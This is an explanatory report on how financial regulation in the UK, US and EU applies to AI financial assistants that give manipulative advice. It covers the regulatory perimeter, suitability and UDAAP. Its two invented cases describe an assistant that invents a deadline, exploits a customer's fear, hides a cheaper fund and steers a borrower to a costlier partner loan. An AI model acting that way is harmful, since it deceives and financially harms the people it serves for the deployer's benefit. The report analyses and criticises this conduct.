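# What financial regulation already says about manipulative advice from AI assistants

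## AI financial assistants and what manipulation means

An AI financial assistant is software, built on a language model, that answers a person's questions about their money, recommends financial products or acts for them. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. The assistant can explain a mortgage or organize a household budget, and it can also sell financial products. Over decades, financial regulators have developed rules that cover a human salesperson who frightens a customer into a poor fund or invents a deadline. The same rules can be used to judge what an assistant tells its users.

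Three sets of rules are the most relevant. Suitability is the duty to recommend only what fits the customer's aims, finances, knowledge and tolerance for risk. The Consumer Duty, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) brought into force in July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. In US consumer finance, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans unfair, deceptive or abusive acts or practices (UDAAP). Roughly, a practice is unfair if it causes customers serious harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that no wider benefit outweighs, deceptive if it misleads them about something that matters, and abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of their confusion, weak position or trust.

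### Three kinds of assistant

The company that offers an assistant to customers (the deployer) is often different from the company that trained the underlying model (the model developer). How financial rules apply depends a good deal on who the deployer is.

Some assistants belong to authorised financial firms, meaning banks, lenders or investment platforms with a regulator's permission to do business. Sierra builds customer-facing assistants like these for other businesses. It calls them agents because they can take actions as well as answer questions. In August 2026 Sierra and Plaid, whose software links apps to bank accounts, let these agents ask a customer for permission to connect an account during a conversation. *Plaid Gives Sierra’s AI Agents Live Access to Bank Accounts* (PYMNTS, 2026) gives the example of a customer who wants help refinancing a loan. A lender that used such an agent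 could look at the customer's account while selling them credit.

Other assistants come inside standalone apps whose makers hold no authorisation. In May 2026, Era, a personal finance app, became the first personal finance connector in the directory of add-ons for Anthropic's assistant Claude. It lets Claude see the user's finances and turns goals into automated actions. Whether an app like that needs authorisation depends on what it does, and users can rarely tell from the screen whether it has it.

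People also ask general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about money, though their developers did not build them for finance. More than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgets, investments and similar topics, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). That May announcement introduced a feature that lets US users link their financial accounts. OpenAI first offered it to Pro subscribers and has since opened it to free users. The feature reads balances and transactions through Plaid and credit reports through Experian, but cannot move money or place trades. OpenAI states in its help page for the feature, *Finances in ChatGPT*, that ChatGPT is neither a registered investment adviser nor a fiduciary, meaning someone legally required to put a client's interests first.

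Anthropic followed in November 2026 with Claude Personal Finance for paying US subscribers. It too has read-only access, to up to two years of transactions (Keverenge, *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*, 2026). Google's Gemini can analyse spending through Google Wallet.

These categories overlap. In *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA's board commissioned, Mills (2026) cites Robinhood and Public, two US investment platforms that let customers connect their own AI agents and have them trade on set criteria. Financial firms have also put their own apps inside ChatGPT, and Mills notes that a customer may then not know whether the firm, the platform or the model developer is responsible for what happened. Assistants are also moving beyond read-only access. A Wallet feature that OpenAI launched in November lets ChatGPT's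 agents make purchases for the user, as Bonk reported in *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026).

Advertising complicates matters further. ChatGPT shows ads on its free and low-cost tiers, and *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines the audience for those tiers. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August 2026 OpenAI was accepting some ads for financial products, under rules that had changed four times since March. In September the company began testing Sponsored Agents, which let a person click an ad and start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors (OpenAI, *Reimagining advertising with AI*). *ChatGPT ads drive over 1% of BestMoney owner's finance conversions* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the owner of BestMoney, a site that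 compares loans and other financial products, gets that share of its conversions from ChatGPT ads. A conversion is a visitor who does what the advertiser hoped for, such as applying for a loan.

Claude's finance feature, by contrast, carries no sponsored recommendations. OpenAI says it does not sort users into advertising audiences based on their conversations. The technology news site The Next Web nonetheless expects scrutiny of a single product that holds both ads and people's bank data. A financial regulator would worry more about an answer that an advertiser has paid to change than about an ad beside an answer.

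### What users believe about their protection

Manipulation does more damage when people trust the source and think someone will compensate them for losses. The best evidence on both points comes from the UK. For the Mills Review, the research firm Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK adults with a bank account in April 2026. The review reports that about 26% trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, but the survey question was a little narrower. In Yonder's *AI Consumer Research*, respondents rated how far such tools "provide reliable financial information or advice". Some 26% called them "somewhat" or "completely" reliable (only 1% chose "completely"), and 36% called them unreliable. Among the 900 people who had used AI for their own finances, 57% called them reliable.

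Yonder also asked what someone can do if they get advice about investment options from a general-purpose tool and something goes wrong. It listed two formal routes, a right to a fair hearing of a complaint and an appeal to the Financial Ombudsman Service (the UK body that settles disputes between customers and financial firms), and the correct answer was that neither applied.

| Answer | All adults | People who use AI for personal finance |
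|---|---|---|
| Correct: no formal route | 40% | 39% |
| Don't know | 39% | 20% |
| Wrong: at least one route exists | 21% | 41% |

The right-hand column is worrying because people who use AI for their finances are no more likely than others to know the right answer, but they are less likely to admit they don't know and about twice as likely to believe in a protection that does not exist. The survey cannot show whether using the tools causes this confidence or whether confident people are more likely to use them.

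A later and much smaller FCA survey had similar results. It covered 666 people aged 18 to 40 who held investments or were considering buying them, so its figures are not directly comparable with Yonder's. Of these, 56% trusted AI tools to help with investing, 44% thought AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 32% wrongly expected compensation if AI advice lost them money, according to FStech's *Young investors trust AI despite gaps in regulatory understanding, warns FCA*.

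Interviews with 45 people for Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Consumer use and understanding of Generative AI* (2024) suggest where the mistaken belief comes from. Participants thought of finance as heavily regulated, assumed that the rules also covered AI tools, and expected the deployer to put things right. Some nevertheless wondered whether a tool would show them the options most profitable to its host. In Yonder's survey, 63% of adults were highly concerned that AI would recommend products that benefit companies over customers. Most people who used AI when shopping for a financial product also checked its answer against other sources, and for the main products a quarter or fewer reported following its suggestion. So the typical user is fairly wary, but those who both rely on the answer and assume they will be protected if it is wrong are exposed.

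### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and nudging

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of influence that people treat as the same in everyday speech. Persuasion is the broadest term and covers any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion does this with relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and it succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it. An adviser persuades rationally by showing a client two funds, their charges and ten years of figures, and arguing for the cheaper one.

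Manipulation is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning instead of offering reasons and evidence. It may exploit a bias or mental shortcut, such as the tendency to want an offer more when it is scarce, or it may misrepresent the facts the person is reasoning from. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is one form of manipulation.

Nudging changes how choices are laid out, for example by making one option the default. Many nudges help people, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out. A design that pushes users towards choices they would not otherwise make is called a dark pattern. Mills expects AI to make the problem worse, because software could learn which prompt, default or bit of friction works on each customer and adjust it in real time. Customers would then see different designs, which would make a dark pattern harder to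 spot than a misleading button on a website.

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that *deliberately* circumvents a person's reasoning. That suits a human salesperson, but with software it raises the question of whether a language model intends anything, and a customer with a bad fund should not have to wait for an answer. Defining manipulation by how the influence works avoids this problem, because a false deadline cuts short the customer's thinking whether or not the model intended it to. The drawback is that an honest mistake, such as a misread closing date, can look identical to the customer.

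Akbulut and colleagues, who went on to test a model's influence on 10,101 people, also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the wrong in how the influence worked, and outcome harm is the loss that follows from the decision. On their account, manipulation always does process harm because it fails to respect the person's ability to decide. It does outcome harm only if it succeeds and the changed belief or choice is bad for the person. Either harm can occur alone. An assistant that invents a deadline does process harm even if the customer sees through it and loses nothing, and a customer who buys shares on honest, balanced advice can still lose money when the market falls. Laws differ in which harm they cover. The EU's AI Act, for instance, prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause significant harm or are likely to.

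### Two conversations

Two invented conversations make these distinctions concrete. The sums carry no currency, because either exchange could take place in London or Chicago.

**INVESTMENT.** A 62-year-old customer has 60,000 in savings and needs 20,000 of it within two years. The assistant urges the customer to put all of it into the deployer's own share fund, which charges 1.5% a year. It does not mention an index fund that tracks a share market and charges 0.2%. It falsely tells the customer that the offer ends tonight, and it plays on the customer's fear of running out of money.

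**LOAN.** A customer owes 6,000 on credit cards. The assistant steers the customer to a three-year loan at 29% from a partner that pays the deployer, even though a loan at 14% is available.

To calculate the cost of the investment advice, we assume that both funds earn 5% a year before charges. After charges, the more expensive fund grows at 3.5% a year and the index fund at 4.8%, so after ten years the savings come to 60,000 × 1.035¹⁰ in the more expensive fund and 60,000 × 1.048¹⁰ in the index fund. For the loans, we assume equal monthly payments over 36 months, with a twelfth of the yearly rate charged each month.

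| | What the assistant recommends | The alternative | Cost to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| INVESTMENT | 84,636 after ten years | 95,888 after ten years | about 11,250 |
| LOAN | 251 a month, 9,052 in all | 205 a month, 7,382 in all | about 1,670 |

The 11,250 is the effect of the charge alone, assuming all the money stays in the fund for ten years. This customer cannot leave it all there that long. If the 20,000 were kept out of the fund from the start, the gap on the remaining 40,000 would be about 7,500. Neither figure includes the risk that share prices are down when the customer has to sell.

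In INVESTMENT, the false deadline is easy to classify. It plants a false belief and takes away time the customer might have used to look up other funds. The talk of running out of money is harder to classify because that is a real risk for a 62-year-old. An adviser who set out how long 60,000 would last at a given rate of spending would be giving a reason. Instead of offering such a calculation, the assistant uses the fear to hurry the customer into a fund whose charges make the shortfall worse. That is manipulation, and the process harm is complete before any money moves. Silence about the index fund is different again, since everything the customer reads about the more expensive fund could be true. The customer weighs the options properly, but the index fund is not among them.

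LOAN is the reverse case. The outcome harm is easy to calculate, at about 46 a month for three years, and it can occur even if the assistant says nothing false. Whether there is process harm depends on how the assistant steers the customer. If it says that 29% is the best rate on offer, it has misrepresented the facts. If it lists both loans with their rates and puts the partner's first, that is a nudge, which the customer can avoid by reading the second line. The most likely version falls between these two. The assistant recommends the partner's loan in a helpful tone, gives true reasons for consolidating card debt, and never mentions the cheaper loan or the payment.

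## Finding out which rules apply

A financial rule protects a customer only if it applies to the business behind the assistant. UK and US law both regulate activities more than technologies, so which rules apply depends on what the assistant does, who offers it and which financial product it discusses. The regulatory perimeter is the line between activities that need a financial regulator's authorisation and those that do not.

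### Investment advice in the UK

Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a business that carries on a regulated activity in the UK without authorisation commits a crime and generally cannot enforce the resulting contracts. Advising on investments is one of those activities. Article 53 of the Regulated Activities Order, in *Part II Specified Activities*, covers advice given to a person as an investor or potential investor (or as an agent for one) on the merits of buying, selling, holding or otherwise dealing in a particular security or similar investment.

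Article 53 covers advice on a "particular" investment, which leaves out much ordinary talk about money. An assistant that says shares have tended to beat cash over ten years has named no product, so the article doesn't apply unless it goes on to recommend one, such as a named share fund. The FCA's guidance on the perimeter, known as PERG, gives worked examples. Under *PERG 8.29 Advice must relate to the merits*, it is advice to recommend taking out an investment, not taking one out, choosing either of two investments, or selling one. An assistant that talks a customer out of an index fund is therefore giving advice. Facts alone are only information, but a provider that selects them to steer the customer can be giving advice.

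The FCA's *PERG 8.30 Medium used to give advice or information* lists interactive software as a way of giving advice, alongside telephone calls and face-to-face meetings. If a program generates signals to buy, sell or hold particular investments, the signals are generally advice, and the person responsible for providing the software is giving it. The exception is software whose user controls the settings and inputs so closely that the signals are really the user's own. The current wording dates from April 2016, but it can be applied to a language model. A customer who writes a rule for screening shares and has the assistant run it could fairly say the result is their own. The exception doesn't cover a customer who types "where should I put my 60,000?", because the software picked the fund.

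In January 2025 the FCA pointed an AI business to this passage when answering its query through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), where UK regulators coordinate their work. According to the DRCF's *FCA Authorisation and Data Protection Considerations for Firms using AI* (2025), the business's product took notes at financial advisers' client meetings and drafted the advisers' letters. The FCA said that article 53 does not apply to advice given to an adviser who uses it to inform their own advice to clients. It also raised article 25, which covers arranging deals in investments and can apply to a business that never deals with the investor directly. A business whose assistant helps to place trades might therefore need permission even if the assistant never gives an opinion. As it usually does, the FCA left the business to work out its own position.

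### Personal recommendations

Article 53 is wider for unauthorised businesses than for authorised ones. A firm already authorised for some other regulated activity gives regulated advice only when it makes a personal recommendation, whereas an unauthorised business does so whenever it advises on the merits of a particular investment. The FCA gives the example of a firm that sorts its products by risk and lets customers work out which category suits them. That is not a personal recommendation, but it is likely to be regulated advice if the firm is unauthorised. The maker of a standalone app can therefore break the law by saying something that a bank is allowed to say.

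A personal recommendation is advice to someone, as an investor, to take a step such as buying or selling a particular investment. To qualify, the advice must also be presented as suitable for that person or be based on their circumstances, and it must not be issued exclusively to the public. The FCA's *PERG 8.30B Personal recommendations* explains this definition in detail, and much of the explanation applies surprisingly well to chatbots.

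A firm can present a product as suitable without saying so, for example by highlighting it with "people like you tend to buy this product". It does not matter whether the product really is suitable, so a firm cannot escape the test by giving bad advice. A customer's circumstances include facts such as income and less tangible things such as appetite for risk. If a customer has given a firm this information and returns through the same channel for a similar service, the customer can reasonably expect the firm to use it. Any recommendation that follows then counts as based on those circumstances, even if the firm ignored them. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations or reads linked bank accounts almost always creates that expectation.

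The FCA also considers filters, which let customers narrow a list of products. A simple filter that shows every product in the risk category the customer chose is not a personal recommendation. It becomes one if the customer's answers interact in a more complicated way, or if the firm suggests what percentage of the money to put into each product. A language model that combines a customer's age, savings and worries is much more complicated than a simple filter. Although anyone can open the website, a tailored answer goes to one person, so the exception for public recommendations does not apply.

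INVESTMENT meets every part of this test. The assistant urges one customer to buy a named fund, and it could be expected to consider that customer's age, savings and plans. A line at the bottom of the screen saying "this is not financial advice" would probably not help the deployer, because the FCA's view is that a disclaimer is unlikely to work where the customer could reasonably expect the firm to have considered their circumstances.

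PERG is guidance, however. It represents the FCA's views and does not bind the courts.

### Business, promotions and credit

Advice needs authorisation only if the provider gives it by way of business, which Mills explains as continuously and for commercial purposes. The legal test for investment advice is a little narrower: the provider must carry on the business of engaging in that kind of activity. The FCA considers how continuous the activity is, whether it has a commercial element, its scale, and its size relative to the provider's unregulated work. A bank or the provider of an app that sells investment tips by subscription easily meets the test, but it is much harder to tell whether the provider of a general-purpose assistant does.

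The ban on unauthorised financial promotions covers a different set of messages. Section 21 of the 2000 Act forbids anyone, in the course of business, to communicate an invitation or inducement to engage in investment activity unless they are authorised or an authorised firm has approved the content. The message need not be advice or take account of anyone's circumstances. An assistant that tells a customer an offer on a share fund ends tonight could be making a promotion, and in INVESTMENT the same sentence is part of both a promotion and a personal recommendation. One exemption lets businesses market some investments to people who certify themselves as wealthy or sophisticated. The FCA wants self-certification removed because consumers often claim a status they do not have. An assistant could easily coax a customer into self-certifying.

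Article 53 does not cover LOAN, since the customer is a borrower, but the assistant is probably doing two other regulated activities, credit broking and debt counselling. A business that introduces a consumer to a lender is generally a credit broker, and the assistant steers the customer to a partner that pays the deployer. A business that advises a borrower on how to pay off an existing debt may be giving debt counselling, and the assistant recommends the new loan as a way to clear the cards.

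### Guidance, targeted support and full advice

UK consumers can get three levels of help with investments and pensions, including guidance and full advice. Guidance provides information or narrows the options without recommending a product to the individual. Full advice is a personal recommendation from an authorised firm. Only about 9% of consumers receive it, largely because it is expensive.

Since April 2026 there has been a level in between, called targeted support. An authorised firm with the right permission defines a group of customers with shared characteristics and makes the same "ready-made suggestion" to everyone in it. The suggestion has to suit people in that group, but the rules are lighter than the ordinary suitability duty. A firm cannot use targeted support to suggest combining pensions or buying a particular annuity (a product that turns savings into regular income).

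The customer in INVESTMENT might meet any of the three:

- **Guidance** would explain how a charge of 1.5% a year eats into savings compared with 0.2%.
- **Targeted support** might suggest a mixed fund to everyone over 60 who holds most of their savings in cash.
- **Full advice** would start from the fact that this person needs 20,000 within two years, and would probably keep that money out of shares.

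It is hard to keep a conversation at the middle level. Once the customer mentions the 20,000, the assistant will seem obtuse if it still gives the group's suggestion, but adjusting its answer moves it towards full advice. Mills reports that regulated firms complain the rules stop them offering the kind of personal help that unregulated AI platforms already provide.

### The dispute over general-purpose assistants

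The FCA wrote in its March 2026 perimeter report that people who ask ChatGPT or Claude for help with financial decisions "aren't receiving regulated advice". They therefore cannot go to the Financial Ombudsman Service or to the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which pays customers when authorised firms fail. The FCA describes these tools as not set up to help with financial advice, research or decisions, but it considers a language model deployed specifically to provide financial advice likely to be inside the perimeter.

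Gareth Fatchett, of the law firm FS Legal Solicitors, disagrees with the regulator's conclusion. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), he accepts the legal complications but argues that the conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny". To test it, his firm asked a selection of widely available models for specific financial advice.

Article 53 gives this challenge some force because it contains no exception for tools built for another purpose. If someone in London asks whether to sell a named fund and the assistant answers yes, the exchange closely resembles the FCA's own worked examples. Because the developer has no authorisation, the answer would not need to be personal for the article to cover it.

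The FCA's conclusion therefore needs more support than the fact that nobody designed the tool for finance. The business test is the most promising source of that support. A developer can argue that its business is providing a general assistant and that investment advice is a tiny part of what it does. But scale also counts, and so many people ask ChatGPT about money that even a tiny share of its conversations can contain a lot of advice. Financial advertising and dedicated finance features weaken the argument further. A US developer may also be able to rely on an exclusion for some advice given from abroad to a customer who made the first approach. The FCA could well be right about most conversations but have stated its position too broadly.

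The FCA's own officials have sounded less certain about recommendations. Insurance Post's *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT* reports that David Geale of the FCA told a member of the House of Lords that AI companies were outside the perimeter, but that matters "get blurry" when people use the tools for some form of recommendation. The peer had pointed out that ChatGPT was taking over some of the work of price comparison websites, which the FCA regulates.

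The Mills Review addressed this problem in its first recommendation. It urged the FCA to review general-purpose assistants within three to six months of July 2026, covering how people use them, what harm they might do and how they affect competition. Lawyers would examine how the tests for advice, business, promotions and arranging apply to a continuous conversation. The FCA would then change its guidance, ask the government to change the regulatory perimeter, or make no changes. Mills also suggested that the FCA seek stronger powers in the longer term, including direct powers under consumer law and under a regime that lets the Treasury bring a specific activity under FCA rules without requiring full authorisation.

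Financial firms liked the idea. In International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, Maria Fritzsche of PIMFA, a trade body for wealth managers and advisers, said the perimeter should change in a way that keeps competition fair for regulated firms. Jonathan Herbst of the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright noted that Mills was not proposing an immediate crackdown on large technology companies.

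The FCA responded on 19 October in a speech by Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the regulator was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its existing work, but does not identify the seventh. Professional Adviser's *FCA: Boundary between regulated and unregulated AI financial advice becoming blurred* (2026) reports that Rusu preferred clarifying the current boundary to simply widening the FCA's remit. She asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" (Grice, 2026, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*), but the FCA set no deadline for them.

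Three days later Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate legislative change despite the risks, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). That leaves little of Mills's longer-term proposal for now. The perimeter review could still go ahead, and could lead to new guidance without legislation. Mills's six-month limit runs until January 2027.

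Asking for disclaimers is hard to reconcile with PERG, where the same regulator warns that a disclaimer often cannot stop a message from being a personal recommendation. The two positions are compatible only if general-purpose assistants are outside the regulatory perimeter for some other reason. In that case, a disclaimer would tell users their legal position without changing it. If the assistants are inside the perimeter, a disclaimer would achieve very little.

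### Investment advisers and publishers in the US

In the US, the regulator depends on the product and the type of firm, so the two conversations fall under different regulators. For INVESTMENT, the starting point is section 202(a)(11) of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which defines an investment adviser as anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others on the value of securities or on whether to buy or sell them. The definition also covers people who regularly issue reports on securities for pay. An adviser generally has to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or with a state.

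Each part of the definition is broad. In a 1987 release, SEC staff took compensation to mean any economic benefit, so a subscription could count even without a separate charge for advice. A provider can be in the business of giving advice even if that isn't its main activity, as long as it gives specific investment advice on more than rare, isolated occasions. This test is stricter for a general-purpose assistant than the UK's, which considers the proportion of regulated work. Automated investment services known as robo-advisers have registered as advisers for years, so running on software is no defence. A developer also doesn't settle the question by stating, as OpenAI does, that its product is not a registered adviser.

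The most promising exclusion is for the publisher of a "bona fide" newspaper, news magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". The Supreme Court interpreted it in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC had revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory company after he was convicted of several offences, including misappropriating a client's funds. Lowe kept publishing investment newsletters, and the SEC sued to stop him.

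Lowe won. Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, held that Congress had not meant to license publishers who offer the same impersonal commentary to every reader. To be exempt, a publication must be genuine, offering disinterested analysis rather than promotion, and it must appear regularly, not be timed to particular market events. Its communications with subscribers must also stay impersonal and not develop into the kind of relationship an adviser has with a client. Three other justices agreed with the result on free speech grounds. They thought the government may license someone who "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand", but not someone who only publishes opinions.

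A chatbot could satisfy parts of this. If an assistant gives everyone who asks about an index fund much the same balanced summary, it resembles a reference work. But it writes each answer on demand, which is hard to call "regular circulation", and the answer becomes personal as soon as it uses what the customer has said about their age, savings or fears. The assistant in INVESTMENT fails both because it tailors its advice and because it promotes the deployer's own fund.

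Two cases from 2000 suggest how courts might treat interactive services. In *SEC v. Park*, a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss the SEC's case against an internet stock-picker known as Tokyo Joe, who was accused of advising paying members individually and misleading them about his own trades. *CFTC v. Vartuli* concerned a program that issued buy and sell signals for currency futures. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech did not cover signals that customers were supposed to follow mechanically. *Vartuli* arose under commodities law, so it is only an analogy, but a close one for an AI agent that also places the trade.

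### When a broker's message becomes a recommendation

Many investment apps are brokers, which carry out customers' trades. A broker is not an investment adviser if its advice is solely incidental to that business and it receives no special compensation for the advice. It has separate duties under Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule in force since 2020. Those duties begin when the broker makes a "recommendation" to a retail customer.

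The SEC chose not to define "recommendation". It relies on the approach of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. FINRA looks at the facts of each case. The main consideration is whether the customer could reasonably take the message as a call to action, or whether it would reasonably influence them to trade a particular security or group of securities. The more closely a broker tailors a message to one customer or a small group, the more likely it is to be a recommendation.

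FINRA's predecessor applied this approach to websites in 2001, in Notice to Members 01-23. Under that notice, a broker does not make a recommendation by offering a search tool that lets customers sort securities by their own criteria. It does make one if it takes in a customer's age, finances, goals and risk tolerance and then displays specific securities to buy. The same is true if it analyses a customer's online activity and sends suggestions based on it, whether or not the customer knows about the analysis. FINRA confirmed in 2024, in Regulatory Notice 24-09, that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology.

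If the deployer in INVESTMENT is a US broker, "buy this fund before tonight" is a very clear call to action.

### Covered persons and the Federal Trade Commission

The UDAAP ban applies to "covered persons", which 12 USC 5481 defines as anyone who offers or provides a consumer financial product or service, together with certain affiliates. The Act also applies to some of their suppliers. The list of services covers lending, loan brokering and "financial advisory services" to consumers on individual financial matters, including help with managing debts.

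For financial advice, Congress wrote in an exclusion that closely follows *Lowe* and covers genuine publications, including investment recommendations "not tailored to the individual needs of a particular consumer". There is a good case that this covers a general-purpose assistant that publishes the same budgeting tips to everyone, but a weak case that it covers one that reads a user's card balances and tells them which debt to pay first. It is an open question whether the second assistant's developer is then a covered person, but under the statute's wording that does not depend on whether the developer calls itself a financial company.

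Congress also gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that enforces the ban, no power over brokers, registered investment advisers and other firms regulated by the SEC when they act in that capacity. A similar limit applies to firms that state securities regulators oversee. If a broker or registered adviser runs the assistant in INVESTMENT, the CFPB cannot treat the assistant's false deadline as a UDAAP violation. The SEC and FINRA would have to address it under their own rules.

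LOAN is the conversation to use for UDAAP. A lender that deploys the assistant is a covered person because it extends credit. A comparison app that steers borrowers to lenders for a fee is a covered person because it brokers loans, and it may also be providing financial advisory services. The carve-out depends on the firm's regulated status, so a company cannot qualify for it just by mentioning securities in the conversation.

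The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the widest reach. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, so the FTC can act against an app maker or a model developer without showing that the assistant provides a financial service. The main exceptions are banks, savings associations and federal credit unions, which other agencies supervise. Section 5 also has no separate ban on abusive practices, a category that includes some conduct that is neither deceptive nor unfair.

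### Where each kind of assistant stands

The table assumes that the assistant discusses particular products with an individual customer.

| Regime | Regulated firm's assistant | Standalone app without authorisation | General-purpose assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UK investment advice** | Covered when it makes a personal recommendation | Needs authorisation for any advice on the merits of a particular investment, if it gives advice by way of business | Outside, according to the FCA; Fatchett disputes this |
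| **UK financial promotions** | May promote, but must be clear, fair and not misleading | Needs an authorised firm's approval or an exemption | Same ban applies; sponsored answers carry the most risk |
| **UK credit broking and debt counselling** | Covered, with the right permission | Needs authorisation if it introduces borrowers to lenders or advises on paying off debts | Unclear, mainly because of the business test |
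| **US adviser and broker rules** | Covered as an adviser, or as a broker when it makes a recommendation | Generally must register if it gives tailored securities advice for compensation | Impersonal answers may fit *Lowe*; tailored ones are unsettled |
| **US UDAAP ban** | Covers banks and lenders; the CFPB cannot act against SEC-regulated firms in that capacity | Covered if it brokers loans or advises on individual finances | Arguably covered when it tailors advice |
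| **FTC Act, section 5** | Covers lenders that are not banks; excludes banks | Covered | Covered |

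## Testing a recommendation for suitability

Suitability rules require a recommendation to fit the person who receives it. An examiner would check what the adviser found out about the customer, what it knew about the product, how it matched the two and what record it kept. INVESTMENT does badly on almost all of these checks, and would have done so even if the assistant had been honest and calm.

The loan recommendation falls outside these rules, which cover investments. If the assistant's advice on paying off the credit cards counts as debt counselling in the UK, the FCA's consumer credit rules require that advice to be appropriate to the customer's circumstances. Recommending a partner's loan at 29% would be hard to defend when one at 14% is available.

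### The rules in the US, the EU and the UK

A US broker that makes a recommendation to an ordinary investor must follow *Regulation best interest*, which is published in the eCFR, the US government's online code of federal rules. The rule's care obligation has three parts. The broker must understand the recommendation's risks, rewards and costs well enough to judge that it could serve some ordinary investors well. The broker must also have a reasonable basis for believing that the recommendation is in this customer's best interest. If the broker recommends a series of trades, they must not be excessive when taken together.

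These parts closely follow the reasonable-basis, customer-specific and quantitative suitability obligations in an older rule, FINRA's *2111. Suitability*. Rule 2111 no longer applies where Regulation Best Interest does, but it still covers a broker's recommendations to customers such as companies, charities and pension funds, and to people who invest for business rather than household purposes. The customer in INVESTMENT is not one of them, but FINRA's guidance on Rule 2111 remains useful because both rules list the same facts about a customer.

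Registered investment advisers owe a fiduciary duty under the Advisers Act. According to the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), this includes a duty of care, and advice can be in the client's best interest only if it is suitable. The SEC can enforce the duty under section 206(2) of the Act by proving negligence, without proving intent, so nobody has to establish what a language model meant to do.

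In the EU, article 25(2) of MiFID II, the investment services directive, requires a firm to obtain the necessary information about a client's knowledge and experience, financial situation and objectives. The firm must then recommend only what is suitable, and in particular what matches the client's risk tolerance and ability to bear losses. The detailed EU rules add that using an automated system does not reduce a firm's responsibility for assessing suitability. In a May 2024 public statement on AI, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, likewise told firms that their management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them.

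The UK kept these rules when it left the EU. They are in chapter 9A of the FCA's conduct of business rules (COBS). Chapter 9 contains similar rules for advice that MiFID does not cover, including much pensions advice. In March 2026 the FCA proposed merging the two chapters, as the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reported. The law firm DWF called the proposals a recalibration "rather than a substantive change".

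The FCA published final rules on 2 December in *PS26/27* (2026) to make it easier to give advice of limited scope. They take effect on 2 June 2027 (Wraight, 2026, *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions*). According to Freshfields (2026), another law firm, the FCA acted partly because firms often collect more information than a suitable recommendation needs, largely to protect themselves from later challenge. An assistant could ask fewer questions under lighter rules, but it is hard to imagine a sound recommendation about this customer's 60,000 that ignored when they need the money.

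### What the adviser must find out

Regulation Best Interest lists the customer's age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, liquidity needs and risk tolerance, along with any other information the customer discloses in connection with the recommendation. Liquidity needs are, roughly, the customer's need to turn investments into cash quickly without a significant loss.

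The assistant in INVESTMENT has information about the customer's age and savings, and about their need to have 20,000 available within two years. It therefore has to take that need into account, even if the customer mentioned it forty messages earlier and the model has since lost track of it.

The assistant also does not know whether the customer has a pension, a salary or debts, any of which could change how large a loss the customer can afford. Asking the customer is usually enough. FINRA explains in its FAQ on Rule 2111 that a broker can generally rely on what a customer says unless there are warning signs, such as apparently inconsistent objectives. The broker cannot fill gaps with assumptions, as a language model could by writing as if a 62-year-old must be about to retire.

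The regimes differ slightly on what a firm may do when information is missing. EU and UK firms must not make a recommendation without the necessary information. FINRA allows one if the broker still knows enough to have a reasonable basis for it. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on care obligations says a firm without sufficient information should generally decline to make a recommendation. The bulletin has no legal force but shows how the SEC's staff read the rules. All three positions are awkward for an assistant designed to answer every question immediately, because complying sometimes means asking the customer for more information first.

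### What it must know about the product

Before recommending the share fund, the adviser has to understand its objectives, risks, charges and exit costs, and how it is likely to perform in different markets. In the SEC staff's view, individual brokers must understand the product themselves and cannot rely solely on their firm's approved list.

The SEC requires advisers to investigate an investment well enough to avoid basing advice on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. It is not obvious how to apply this to software. A language model can fluently describe a fund from training data that is two years out of date, and the description would look the same if the fund's charge had changed since. An assistant would presumably have to look up the fund's current documents before each recommendation, and someone at the firm would have to check that it does.

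INVESTMENT contains one clear factual error, the claim that the offer ends tonight. An examiner could count this error as a failure to know the product's terms, but that finding would not cover most of what is wrong with INVESTMENT.

### Matching the product to the customer

The two-year need is the most serious problem. The customer could sell the fund within days, but nobody knows at what price. If share prices fall by 30% just before the customer needs the cash, then, ignoring charges and interest, the 60,000 becomes 42,000, and 22,000 remains after the customer takes out 20,000. Even if prices then recover completely, the remainder grows to only about 31,400. A customer who had kept the 20,000 in a savings account and invested the rest would have 40,000 at the same point.

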